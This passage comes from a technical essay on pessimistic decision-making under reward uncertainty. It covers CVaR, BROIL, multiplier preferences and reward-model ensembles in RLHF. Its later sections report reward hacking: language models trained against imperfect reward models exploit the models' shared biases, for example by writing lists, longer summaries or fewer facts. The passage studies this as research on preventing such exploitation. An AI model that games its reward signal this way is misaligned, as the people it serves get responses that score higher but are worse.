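CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/α) · Σ_θ μ(θ) · max(0, σ − V_θ(π)) ]

Here σ is a threshold, and the sum is the average shortfall below it. To see why this agrees with the adversary, take any σ and any reweighted posterior μ′ that respects the cap. Then

Σ_θ μ′(θ) · V_θ(π) ≥ σ − Σ_θ μ′(θ) · max(0, σ − V_θ(π)) ≥ σ − (1/α) · Σ_θ μ(θ) · max(0, σ − V_θ(π))

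The first inequality comes from dropping any surplus above σ, and the second from the cap on the adversary's weights. So no threshold gives a value above the adversary's minimum. The two are equal when σ is the return at the edge of the worst fraction, because the adversary then gives the maximum weight to every return below σ and none to any return above it.

The whole BROIL objective is also a worst case over posteriors, since it mixes the original μ with the adversary's μ′. The mixture gives each hypothesis between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/α times its original posterior probability. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that is between 0.5 and 5.5 times. BROIL is therefore maxmin expected utility with a set of priors whose size the designer controls through λ and α.

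### Turning it into a linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves such problems quickly. Brown and colleagues reach one by describing a policy through its occupancies. The occupancy x(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. In these terms, the value of a policy under hypothesis i is linear:

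V_i = Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) · r_i(s, a)

The occupancies must be consistent with the way the world works. For every state s′,

Σ_a x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s′ given s, a) · x(s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P gives the transition probabilities. The program draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior, with probabilities p_i, and adds a shortfall variable z_i for each. It then maximises

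λ · Σ_i p_i · V_i + (1 − λ) · ( σ − (1/α) · Σ_i p_i · z_i )

subject to the consistency constraints, x ≥ 0, z_i ≥ 0 and z_i ≥ σ − V_i. Dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the probability with which the policy takes that action there. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

The program works only if the pessimism is limited to ignorance about the reward. The occupancies x are averages over chance, and two policies with the same occupancies can have very different spreads of return, so x alone does not determine the CVaR of the return. Replacing CVaR with a percentile of the V_i would also break the method, because optimising a percentile is NP-hard in general.

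The optimal policy may randomise. Each V_i averages over the policy's own coin tosses before the adversary chooses, so BROIL counts the full benefit of tossing a coin between Unclear and Mirror. In the debate about Raiffa's coin, this corresponds to assuming that the reward is settled before the agent tosses.

### Machines and red cells

Brown and colleagues tried BROIL first on a factory's machine-replacement problem. A machine ages through four states, and in each one the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing is low on average, but its distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions from this prior and used the worst 1%. (They write this as α = 0.99, since their α is the share of cases outside the tail.)

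At λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts, because doing nothing gives a higher average return. As λ falls, it starts to replace them some of the time. At λ = 0 it replaces them with some probability in the second and third states, and always in the fourth. Lowering λ improves the worst cases considerably, with a small loss in average return.

The worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so the result could depend on which ones were drawn. Ruan and colleagues show the problem in a simple simulation with two actions, one slightly better than the other, and 1,000 sampled rewards for each. When the rewards had heavy tails, comparing the 10th percentiles identified the better action much more reliably than comparing the CVaRs. Their method optimises a mixture of the average and a percentile, and allows for errors in the reward distribution. They report that it did better than BROIL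 on both average and percentile returns.

The other study used a grid of white and red cells, both of unknown reward, with an exit in one corner. A demonstrator walked to the exit over white cells. This suggested that red was worse than white, but not how much worse. It also didn't show what to do where the shortest way out crossed red. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from its posterior and used the worst 5%.

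The policy for λ = 1 and, more surprisingly, the policy for λ = 0 both took the shortcut through red. Under some of the worst hypotheses, white cells also had high penalties, which added up over a long path. Brown and colleagues also tried subtracting the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis from V_θ(π). With that baseline, the most cautious policy avoided red altogether.

The baseline reverses the choice when, for example, the long route crosses five white cells, the shortcut crosses one white cell and one red cell, and the demonstrator also crossed five white cells.

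| | White −1, red −10 | White −4, red −5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | −5 | −20 | −20 |
| Shortcut | −11 | −9 | −11 |
| Long route minus demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut minus demonstrator | −6 | +11 | −6 |

When white carries a large penalty, the demonstrator also does badly, so subtracting her return removes that loss from the comparison. This baseline also solves part of the earlier problem with maxmin. Adding 100 to every return under one hypothesis no longer changes the choice, because the 100 is also added to her return and cancels. The comparison still favors doing what she did.

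Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beat two other imitation methods on both average return and CVaR. However, they calculated both measures using the same posterior that BROIL had optimised over, with no true reward to check against. No method can beat an exact optimum on the measure being maximised, so this comparison doesn't show that BROIL's policies come closer to what a demonstrator wants.

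### A version for larger problems

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements. Its algorithm runs the current policy, scores every trajectory under each sampled reward function, and averages each function's scores to estimate its V_i. It finds σ by trying each V_i as the threshold. It then adjusts the policy, weighting each hypothesis by λ + (1 − λ)/α times its probability if V_i is at or below σ, and by λ times its probability otherwise. These two weights are the adversary's upper and lower limits from the reweighted posterior.

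In one test, a robot could cross a grey region that was worth entering on average but carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. At high λ the robot went straight across, and as λ fell it took longer detours. But the policy trained at λ = 0 had a worse average return and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Training became unstable because so little of the sample affected each adjustment.

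Other tests hid the true reward from the agent. In TrashBot, a robot had to learn from three comparisons between demonstrations that it should collect trash and stay out of a grey border. The main competing method, Bayesian REX, used the same kind of posterior but maximised the average reward.

| Task | Measure | Average reward (Bayesian REX) | Policy-gradient BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | Pieces of trash collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
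| TrashBot | Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps in the unknown region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

The robot arm experiment is the closest to Lavaland. No demonstration entered the unknown region, so its reward could be anything from −1 to +1 under the posterior, and the mean happened to be positive. Unlike the original Lavaland experiment, this one compares an averaging agent with a pessimistic agent when both have a posterior over rewards. The difference between the two agents supports the earlier algebra, in which most of the avoidance came from the planner. However, the result comes from only three training runs, with wide variation between episodes, and the pessimistic agent's caution would have reduced its reward if the region had been good.

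In TrashBot, pessimism corrected a different fault. Under the average reward, being in the white area was worth about as much as collecting trash, so the agent had little reason to collect any. But the white area had a negative value under many of the individual hypotheses, and a pessimistic policy, which had to do well under those too, could not rely on standing there.

A method that applied CVaR to trajectories, using a single learned reward, collected only 1.1 pieces. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the method protecting against chance when the real problem was ignorance of the reward.

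The choice of λ is a weakness of these results. Javed and colleagues report the best value they tried for TrashBot, 0.8. The best value for an Atari boxing game was 0.3, and the robot arm used 0.15. An agent that does not know its true reward cannot tune λ by checking which value earns the most true reward.

### Learning caution from training

Grau-Moya and colleagues had agents learn each attitude from experience instead of writing it into the objective. To teach risk aversion, the training environment multiplies each possible outcome's probability by exp(−k · value) after the agent acts, then rescales, so outcomes the agent values more become less likely. With k = 0.1, Coin's chance of giving 10 falls from 50% to 27%, and the agent learns to value it at 2.7. If the environment first fixes the true hypothesis, Unclear has only one possible outcome, so its value stays at 5. The method therefore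 belongs with those that are pessimistic only within each hypothesis.

For ambiguity aversion, they trained 20 networks to choose between urns of white, green and red marbles, then froze them. The networks gave similar values for urns with these colours but conflicting values when a new colour appeared. Another network made the final choice using only the average and spread of the 20 values. It learned how to choose when the values conflicted by training on urns that also contained blue marbles. The test added yellow marbles, which none of the networks had been trained on. The agent avoided urns with yellow marbles if the blue ones had been bad, and preferred them if the blue ones had been good.

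The agent behaves in an ambiguity-averse way, but the cause is closer to the pessimistic belief in hypothesis C. It has learned that unfamiliar things tend to be bad, and it could have learned the opposite from different training. Its caution will be reliable only to the extent that the unfamiliar things it meets later resemble those it met in training.

### When an estimate mistakes chance for ignorance

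All the methods that separate ignorance from chance rely on estimates, and estimates from a finite sample can mix the two. Depeweg and colleagues draw several hypotheses and simulate several runs under each. They estimate chance from the variance among runs under the same hypothesis, and ignorance from the variance between the hypotheses' averages. But the averages also vary by chance. If Rob simulates Coin ten times under each hypothesis, with separate coin flips, the averages will have a variance of about 25/10 = 2.5, even though the hypotheses agree exactly. With b = 1, he would penalize Coin by about 1.6 for ignorance that does not exist.

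More runs reduce the error. When only the reward is unknown, an algorithm can score the same runs under every hypothesis. This removes the error entirely for Coin, because both hypotheses then give the same average, however lucky the runs were. The policy-gradient version of BROIL already scores runs this way.

The opposite mistake is easy to make with a network that learns a distribution of returns. If each training episode draws a reward hypothesis at random and records only the return, Unclear returns 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest, just as Coin does. The network can't learn to tell them apart from any amount of this data unless it is also given the hypothesis drawn for each episode.

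Ensembles can also understate ignorance when their networks' predictions agree more than they should. *SENTINEL* gives less weight to networks whose predictions are far from the pooled prediction. In a pole-balancing task, doing this moderately led to fewer falls than weighting the networks almost equally or relying on one. This down-weighting makes the estimate more stable, but a network that disagrees may be the only sign that the current state is unlike the training data.

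Depeweg and colleagues found that the split between ignorance and chance also depends on how the agent approximates its posterior. One setting of their approximation closely matched a slower and more accurate method, but other settings, including a widely used one, did not. Using the setting that matched, they tested whether separating the two uncertainties helps a learner choose which data to collect. A learner that collected data where ignorance was greatest predicted new data better on two of three problems than one that collected data where total uncertainty was greatest. On the third, ignorance and total uncertainty rose in the same places, and separating the uncertainties made little difference.

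## How can implausible worst cases be given less weight?

BROIL's adversary can reweight the hypotheses without penalty, up to a cap on each one's probability. Under multiplier preferences, the adversary can choose any distribution over the hypotheses, but it incurs a penalty that grows as that distribution moves away from the agent's posterior. Hansen and Sargent (2001) developed the idea for economics in *Robust control and model uncertainty*. Their decision maker regards their one model as an approximation and worries about alternatives that would be hard to tell apart from it statistically.

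With reward hypotheses in place of economic models, the value of a policy π is

min over μ′ of [ Σ_θ μ′(θ) · V_θ(π) + κ · KL(μ′ ‖ μ) ]

where KL(μ′ ‖ μ) = Σ_θ μ′(θ) · ln( μ′(θ) / μ(θ) ) is the KL divergence of the adversary's distribution from the posterior. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. The adversary wants a low total, so the charge discourages it from moving far. The parameter κ is the price per unit of divergence, measured in units of reward.

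### From the adversary to a formula

The minimum has a closed form. Let C = Σ_θ μ(θ) · exp(−V_θ(π)/κ), and define a tilted posterior

μ*(θ) = μ(θ) · exp(−V_θ(π)/κ) / C

which gives more weight to hypotheses under which the policy does badly. Taking logarithms and solving for V_θ(π) gives −κ ln C − κ ln( μ*(θ)/μ(θ) ). Substituting this into the adversary's total turns it into

−κ ln C + κ · KL(μ′ ‖ μ*)

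Only the last term depends on μ′, and it is lowest, at zero, when μ′ = μ*. So the adversary chooses the tilted posterior, and the policy's value is

−κ ln Σ_θ μ(θ) · exp(−V_θ(π)/κ)

This is the certainty equivalent that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use, with k = 1/κ. It is also the smooth model with an exponential φ.

For Unclear with κ = 5, the sum is ½ · e⁻² + ½ ≈ 0.568, so the value is −5 ln 0.568 ≈ 2.83. The next table shows why the adversary stops where it does.

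| Probability given to B | Average return | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.64 | 2.83 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

Coin is still worth 5 and Sure 4, because A and B agree about them and the adversary gains nothing by reweighting.

When κ is large, the value is roughly the average return minus the variance in return between hypotheses divided by 2κ, so it approaches the average as κ grows. At κ = 100, Unclear is worth 4.88. As κ shrinks, the hypothesis with the lowest return dominates the sum, and the value approaches that return, as in maxmin. At κ = 1, Unclear is worth 0.69. Unclear becomes worth more than Sure when κ rises above about 12.2.

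### The price of a hypothesis

The adversary can always put all its weight on one hypothesis θ, for a penalty of κ · ln(1/μ(θ)). A policy is therefore worth at most V_θ(π) plus that penalty, for every θ. With κ = 5, the penalty is 3.5 points for a hypothesis with probability one half, 23 points for one with probability 1%, and 69 points for one with probability one in a million.

This gives implausible hypotheses less influence. If A is 99% likely, Unclear is worth 9.69 with κ = 5, while a maxmin agent still values it at 0.

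But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the implausibility, so a large enough loss can outweigh it. Suppose a policy returns 10 except under a one-in-a-million hypothesis, where it returns −100. Its average return is 9.9999, but with κ = 5 its value is −31. CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior would value it at 9.999, because the cap stops the adversary from raising the hypothesis's probability above one in 100,000. A cap is therefore better at preventing far-fetched disasters from dominating the agent's choices.

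The charge also makes the agent's caution depend on the stakes. With κ = 5, Rob never values an object worth nothing under B at more than 3.47, even if it is worth a million under A, so he would take Sure instead. When the stakes are small, he is nearly neutral. If he splits Unclear into ten steps, each worth 1 under A and 0 under B, and values each step separately with κ = 5, the total is 4.75, compared with 2.83 when he values Unclear as a whole.

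Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, found the same effect in decisions over short periods. As the period shrinks, less utility is at stake, but the adversary's penalty for changing the prior stays the same, so the caution disappears. They suggest shrinking κ in proportion to the period. With κ = 0.5 for each of Rob's ten steps, the total is 2.83 again.

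A fixed limit on divergence avoids the dependence on stakes. In the other problem that Hansen and Sargent consider, the adversary can choose any distribution whose divergence is below a limit η, without penalty. They show that, under certain conditions, each solution to one problem also solves the other for some matching penalty or limit. The two rules still rank options differently overall. With η = 0.33, the adversary can raise the probability of B to 0.88 whatever the stakes. An object worth 100 under A and 0 under B is then worth about 11.9, so Rob takes it over Sure, whereas with κ = 5 he doesn't.

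### Why KL divergence?

Caps, budgets and charges all belong to one family. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, value an option f by

min over p of ( E_p[u(f)] + c(p) )

where c(p) is the cost of the distribution p to the adversary. The function u expresses the person's attitude to risk, and c expresses her attitude to ambiguity. Maxmin expected utility makes every distribution in the set C free and every other one infinitely expensive. Ordinary expected utility makes everything infinitely expensive except the agent's own posterior. Multiplier preferences set c(p) to κ times the KL divergence.

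This family, unlike maxmin, allows preferences to change with the stakes. With κ = 5, Rob prefers Unclear to a sure 2. But when every payoff is multiplied by ten, he prefers the sure 20 to an object worth 100 under A and 0 under B.

Many other penalties also grow with distance from the reference distribution. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) gives a reason to single out KL divergence. If someone with variational preferences also obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, and considers at least three disjoint events possible, the penalty must be a multiple of the KL divergence, or else infinite for every distribution except the reference, which gives expected utility. The principle implies that the preferences have the form Σ μ · φ(u), and they are variational only if φ is exponential or linear.

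That argument supports KL divergence only if the sure-thing principle is worth keeping, and Ellsberg's respondents violated it. In the three-colour urn, an adversary can reproduce their usual choices by reweighting the possible compositions of the urn, but not by reweighting the colours directly. Reweighting compositions works because bets on red and on black-or-yellow each have the same expected utility under every composition.

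### Ambiguity aversion or just a more concave utility?

When each hypothesis fixes what every option pays, ambiguity aversion also has the same effect on choices as risk aversion under multiplier preferences. An agent with a linear u and an adversary with κ = 5 ranks such options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with the more concave utility −exp(−x/5) does. Nobody could tell the two agents apart from these choices, a point Strzalecki credits to several earlier authors.

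Coin is the only one of Rob's four options that the two agents value differently, at 5 for the first agent and 2.83 for the second. We need options that involve objective chance to describe the first agent as ambiguity-averse. In Strzalecki's later theorem, a second source of subjective uncertainty can replace objective chance, as long as the agent is allowed to treat the two sources differently.

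Objective chance also makes κ measurable. Strzalecki proposes asking a person to state her certainty equivalents for two bets, one on an urn with known contents and one on an urn with unknown contents. The answer for the known urn determines the curvature of u, and the answer for the unknown urn then determines κ. Alice could set Rob's κ in a similar way by deciding what sure payoff he should value the same as Unclear. If she chooses 4, κ is about 12.2. Because the effect of κ depends on the stakes, that setting would make him far more cautious about an object worth 1,000 or 0.

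When the options involve chance, the caution is about ignorance only if the adversary does not change the probabilities of outcomes under each hypothesis. Hansen and Miao set out two problems. In one, the adversary changes only the prior over hypotheses, which gives the formula above. In the other, it can change the whole joint distribution of hypotheses and outcomes, and its best choice is to shift probability towards bad outcomes in the pooled distribution. The next table uses κ = 5 and includes Mixed, an option that yields 10 or 6 under A and 4 or 0 under B.

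| What the adversary changes | Coin | Unclear | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of hypotheses only | 5 | 2.83 | 4.15 |
| Probabilities of pooled outcomes | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.76 |

The agent in the second row behaves exactly like the one with utility −exp(−x/5). Two programs can therefore share a formula and a value of κ and still treat Coin differently.

### Pessimism for learned rewards

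To train a language model from human feedback, developers usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons between responses and then train the language model to score well on it. A standard reward model gives each response a single number, with no indication of how uncertain that number is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the number with a probability distribution over the response's reward, which might come from an ensemble of reward models. An adversary can shift this distribution if it pays for the KL divergence. The response's effective reward is then

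−κ ln E[ exp(−r/κ) ]

where r is the uncertain reward. If r has a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the expectation is exp(−m/κ + s²/(2κ²)), so the effective reward is exactly m − s²/(2κ). (In their notation, this is μ − σ²/2β.)

Developers had already tried three rules for combining an ensemble's scores: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the formula. It approaches the average as κ grows and the minimum as κ shrinks toward zero. When the scores are normally distributed, it gives the variance penalty, with a multiple of 1/(2κ).

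The variance penalty can fail badly when the scores are not normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, of which eight give a suspect response a high score (say, 10) and two flag it with a low score (say, 0).

| κ | Exact effective reward | Average minus variance/(2κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.56 | 7.56 |
| 5 | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| 1 | 1.61 | −0.89 |

At κ = 5, the variance penalty is less cautious than the exact formula. At κ = 1, it gives the response a lower score than any of the ten models does, which no reweighting of the models could produce.

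Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and estimates of the distribution's finer shape are worse. The exact formula also tends to be too high when computed from a few samples, and a single low score can dominate it if κ is small. Neither rule helps if the models make the same mistake, because their spread then understates the true uncertainty. The paper is purely theoretical, but it cites earlier experiments in which pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking.

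The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign. Some researchers treat choosing a policy as Bayesian inference, where a response counts as "optimal" with probability proportional to exp(r/κ). Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of κ ln E[exp(r/κ)], which is at least as high as the mean. A response with Unclear's two possible rewards would have an effective reward of 7.17 instead of 2.83. This inference therefore makes the language model favour uncertain responses, and the pessimism comes entirely from adding an adversary.

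### One KL penalty on the adversary, another on the policy

The usual objective for training a language model on a reward is the average reward minus a KL penalty, τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the original model, called the reference policy, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/τ).

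This penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model, while κ limits how far the adversary moves from the estimated reward distribution. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two have distinct roles but set κ = τ "for simplicity". They describe the variance penalty of 1/(2κ) as a principled default that needs no tuning. However, the derivation doesn't require κ = τ, so a developer who wants a particular degree of pessimism still has to choose κ.

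Suppose a language model chooses between a response with Unclear's rewards and one with Sure's. The reference policy picks each half the time, and τ = 1. If the reward is the average, the trained policy picks Unclear 73% of the time. With an adversary, this falls to 24% at κ = 5 and about 4% at κ = τ = 1.

The two penalties are easy to confuse because the one on the policy also has an adversary behind it. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that maximising reward with a policy penalty is equivalent to maximising the worst case over certain changes to the reward. If the adversary lowers the reward of response y by Δ(y), the allowed changes are those that satisfy

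Σ_y π₀(y) · exp(Δ(y)/τ) ≤ 1

The worst change for a policy π subtracts Δ(y) = τ ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) from the reward of each response y. This lowers the reward of responses that π gives more often than the reference policy π₀ and raises the reward of those it gives less often. In the example without an adversary on the hypotheses, Unclear's reward falls from 5 to 4.62 and Sure's rises from 4 to 4.62. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the optimal policy always makes the changed rewards equal in this way.

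They suggest that an agent might use this result to turn uncertainty about its reward into a policy penalty. However, the set of allowed changes depends only on the reference policy and τ, not on the posterior over rewards. The changes would be the same if Coin replaced Unclear, or if the reward were certain to be 5. In their grid-world experiment, an agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping in water. When the agent was next to the goal, the implicit adversary lowered the reward for stepping onto the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water, only because the trained agent favoured the goal more than a uniform reference policy did.

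The equivalence comes with a guarantee that, under every allowed change, the policy earns at least the value of the penalised objective, which is 4.62 in the example. But hypothesis B is not an allowed change, because it lowers Unclear's reward from 5 to 0 and leaves Sure's at 4. The sum is then ½ · exp(5/τ) + ½, which exceeds 1 however large τ is. If B is true, the policy earns an average of only 1.08.

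### Scoring each response separately

The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' formula chooses a new distribution for every pair of prompt and response. Multiplier preferences over policies give it a single choice, made after it has seen the policy's average return under each hypothesis. The two approaches value an even mix of Unclear and Mirror differently:

−5 ln( ½ · e^(−5/5) + ½ · e^(−5/5) ) = 5

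½ · 2.83 + ½ · 2.83 = 2.83

The first line judges the policy as a whole. The mix averages 5 under both A and B, so the adversary can't lower its value by changing their probabilities. The second line judges each response and then averages. The adversary gives B a probability of 0.88 when scoring Unclear and gives A a probability of 0.88 when scoring Mirror, though no single posterior could do both. Scoring responses separately can never give a policy a higher value than scoring it as a whole, because an adversary that chooses separately for each response could still make the same choice every time.

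The difference grows when a language model answers many prompts. Suppose it answers 100, and each answer is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If the uncertainties are independent, the average over the 100 answers is almost certainly close to 5, and with κ = 5 the policy is worth 4.98. If one unknown fact about what people want determines all 100 rewards, the policy is worth 2.83. Scoring each answer separately gives 2.83 in both cases, so the score doesn't show whether the errors are independent or shared.

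Scoring each response separately is convenient because it produces one number per response and fits into existing training programs. But judging the whole policy need not take much more computation. An algorithm could average each reward model's scores over a batch of responses, as the policy-gradient version of BROIL does, and then weight each model by exp(−average/κ). This requires the models' scores to be comparable across prompts and each model to represent one consistent hypothesis about what people want. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random starting points may not meet the second requirement.

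Judging the whole policy also assumes that only its average matters. Under either hypothesis, half the responses from the even mix are worthless, and someone who asks a single question gets just one response. A designer who cares about each person's answer may therefore want some pessimism about individual responses, even when the errors cancel across the policy.

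## Does penalising reward uncertainty improve language models?

Lowering a response's reward when reward models disagree about it should make a language model less likely to exploit the reward models' mistakes. In experiments since 2023, mostly on small models, these penalties have usually helped. But part of the gain comes from averaging several reward models, which involves no pessimism, and the penalties miss any mistake that all the reward models share.

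To fit a reward model to people's comparisons, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single score r, and adjust the whole network until the scores predict which of two responses to a prompt people preferred. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Only the difference between two responses to the same prompt matters, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would fit the data equally well. This is harmless in a single model, but the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless if each member has a different zero point. Maxmin has the same problem with reward hypotheses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve it by adding a small training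 penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

### Higher scores and worse responses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of training a language model against an imperfect reward model. They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as true quality, and trained proxy reward models on its choices. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. It then levelled off or fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

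The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The optimizer's curse applies because the reward model tends to overrate the response it scores highest.

More comparisons make the proxy more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different responses and carries no information about the rest. The best a policy can do with the data is therefore to find the best of those 2M. A limit K on the policy's KL divergence from the original model restricts the gain in a second way, and together they give

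average gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 16%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a larger K gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy without any more information to use. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-of-logarithm form fitted the results closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation.

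### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model to test whether pessimism can prevent overoptimisation. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined the scores using three rules: the average, the minimum and the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues later derived all three rules from one formula.

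With best-of-n sampling and correct labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. One of them, the average, is not pessimistic, so most of this gain seems to have come from using several models.

Pessimism mattered more when the labels were unreliable. Human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. The ensembles improved the final score by up to about 75%, but the language model overoptimised when it used their average, though not with either pessimistic rule.

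In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. The pessimistic rules seem to have helped by steering the language model away from responses that some members of the ensemble overrated. With flipped labels, training on the ensemble's average reward increased the variance between members about 2.5 times, while training with the variance penalty increased it by only about 20%.

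Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, trained reward models on human comparisons instead of a gold model's choices. Their paper reports a research experiment, not how Google trains its products. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members all came from the same run.

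They measured quality with two automatic judges, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons and a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not seen them. For summarising Reddit posts, they selected responses by best-of-n with the 3-billion-parameter reward models. The first judge rated the selected summary above the starting model's summary in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles averaged their members' rewards.

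Adding pessimism made little difference. The average was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on this task, though. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead recommends the minimum, on the grounds that it handles ignorance better and is simple to implement. The studies used different models and data, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum does badly when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar, because it discards every score but the lowest.

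Sharing parameters between ensemble members saves compute but also makes the members more similar. In *Scalable Ensembling*, the members share an encoder and each has only its own output layer. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own LoRA adapters (small trainable add-ons) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the output layer. This fits Google's results, in which members that shared more of their training were less useful.

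### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models of a given size scored about equally well on ordinary test data. At 3 billion parameters, they predicted 71.4% of the summary comparisons correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. An ensemble can use this disagreement to catch errors that only some of its members make.

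Penalising disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can't catch errors that all the members share. In the preference comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble favoured these changes.

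The scores within an ensemble tend to differ for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but the ensemble can be overconfident about responses unlike anything in its training data. Optimisation pushes a language model towards these unfamiliar responses. The judges can make the same mistakes as the ensemble. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble.

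### Training a pessimistic reward model

An ensemble catches a mistake only if one of its random seeds happens to produce a model that doesn't make it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for such a model deliberately. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π₀) + β · L(r)

Here V_r(π) is the average score that reward model r gives to responses from policy π, π_r is best-of-n sampling with r as the scorer, π₀ is a fixed reference policy, and L(r) measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons. At each step, the program finds the responses that r currently scores highest and lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses, as far as the comparisons allow.

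PET is closely related to multiplier preferences. L(r) is the negative logarithm of the probability that r gives to the choices people made. If every reward model is equally likely at the start, β · L(r) equals β · ln(1/μ(r)) plus a constant. This is the previous section's penalty on an adversary that puts all its weight on one hypothesis, with β in place of κ. Subtracting the reference policy's score cancels the arbitrary zero for each prompt, as the demonstrator baseline does in BROIL.

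PET could in principle correct a mistake that every reward model in an ensemble makes. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses in the assistant data, so a reward model could probably score lists lower and still predict the comparisons about as well. Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries and film reviews, not on the assistant data. With best-of-n sampling, PET raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0% to 39.2%.

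They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning on the pessimistic reward, with no KL penalty. It moved far from the original model but performed at least as well as leading alternatives. On the film reviews, where the true reward was known, its true reward was significantly higher. A large KL divergence is therefore not in itself a sign of reward hacking, and penalising it can rule out good policies. However, the method's theoretical guarantee covers best-of-n policies whose responses resemble the comparison data, so it may not cover a model trained by unrestricted reinforcement learning. A developer also has to choose β. If β is too high, the reward model stays close to the ordinary one, and if it is too low, the scores stop reflecting the comparisons.

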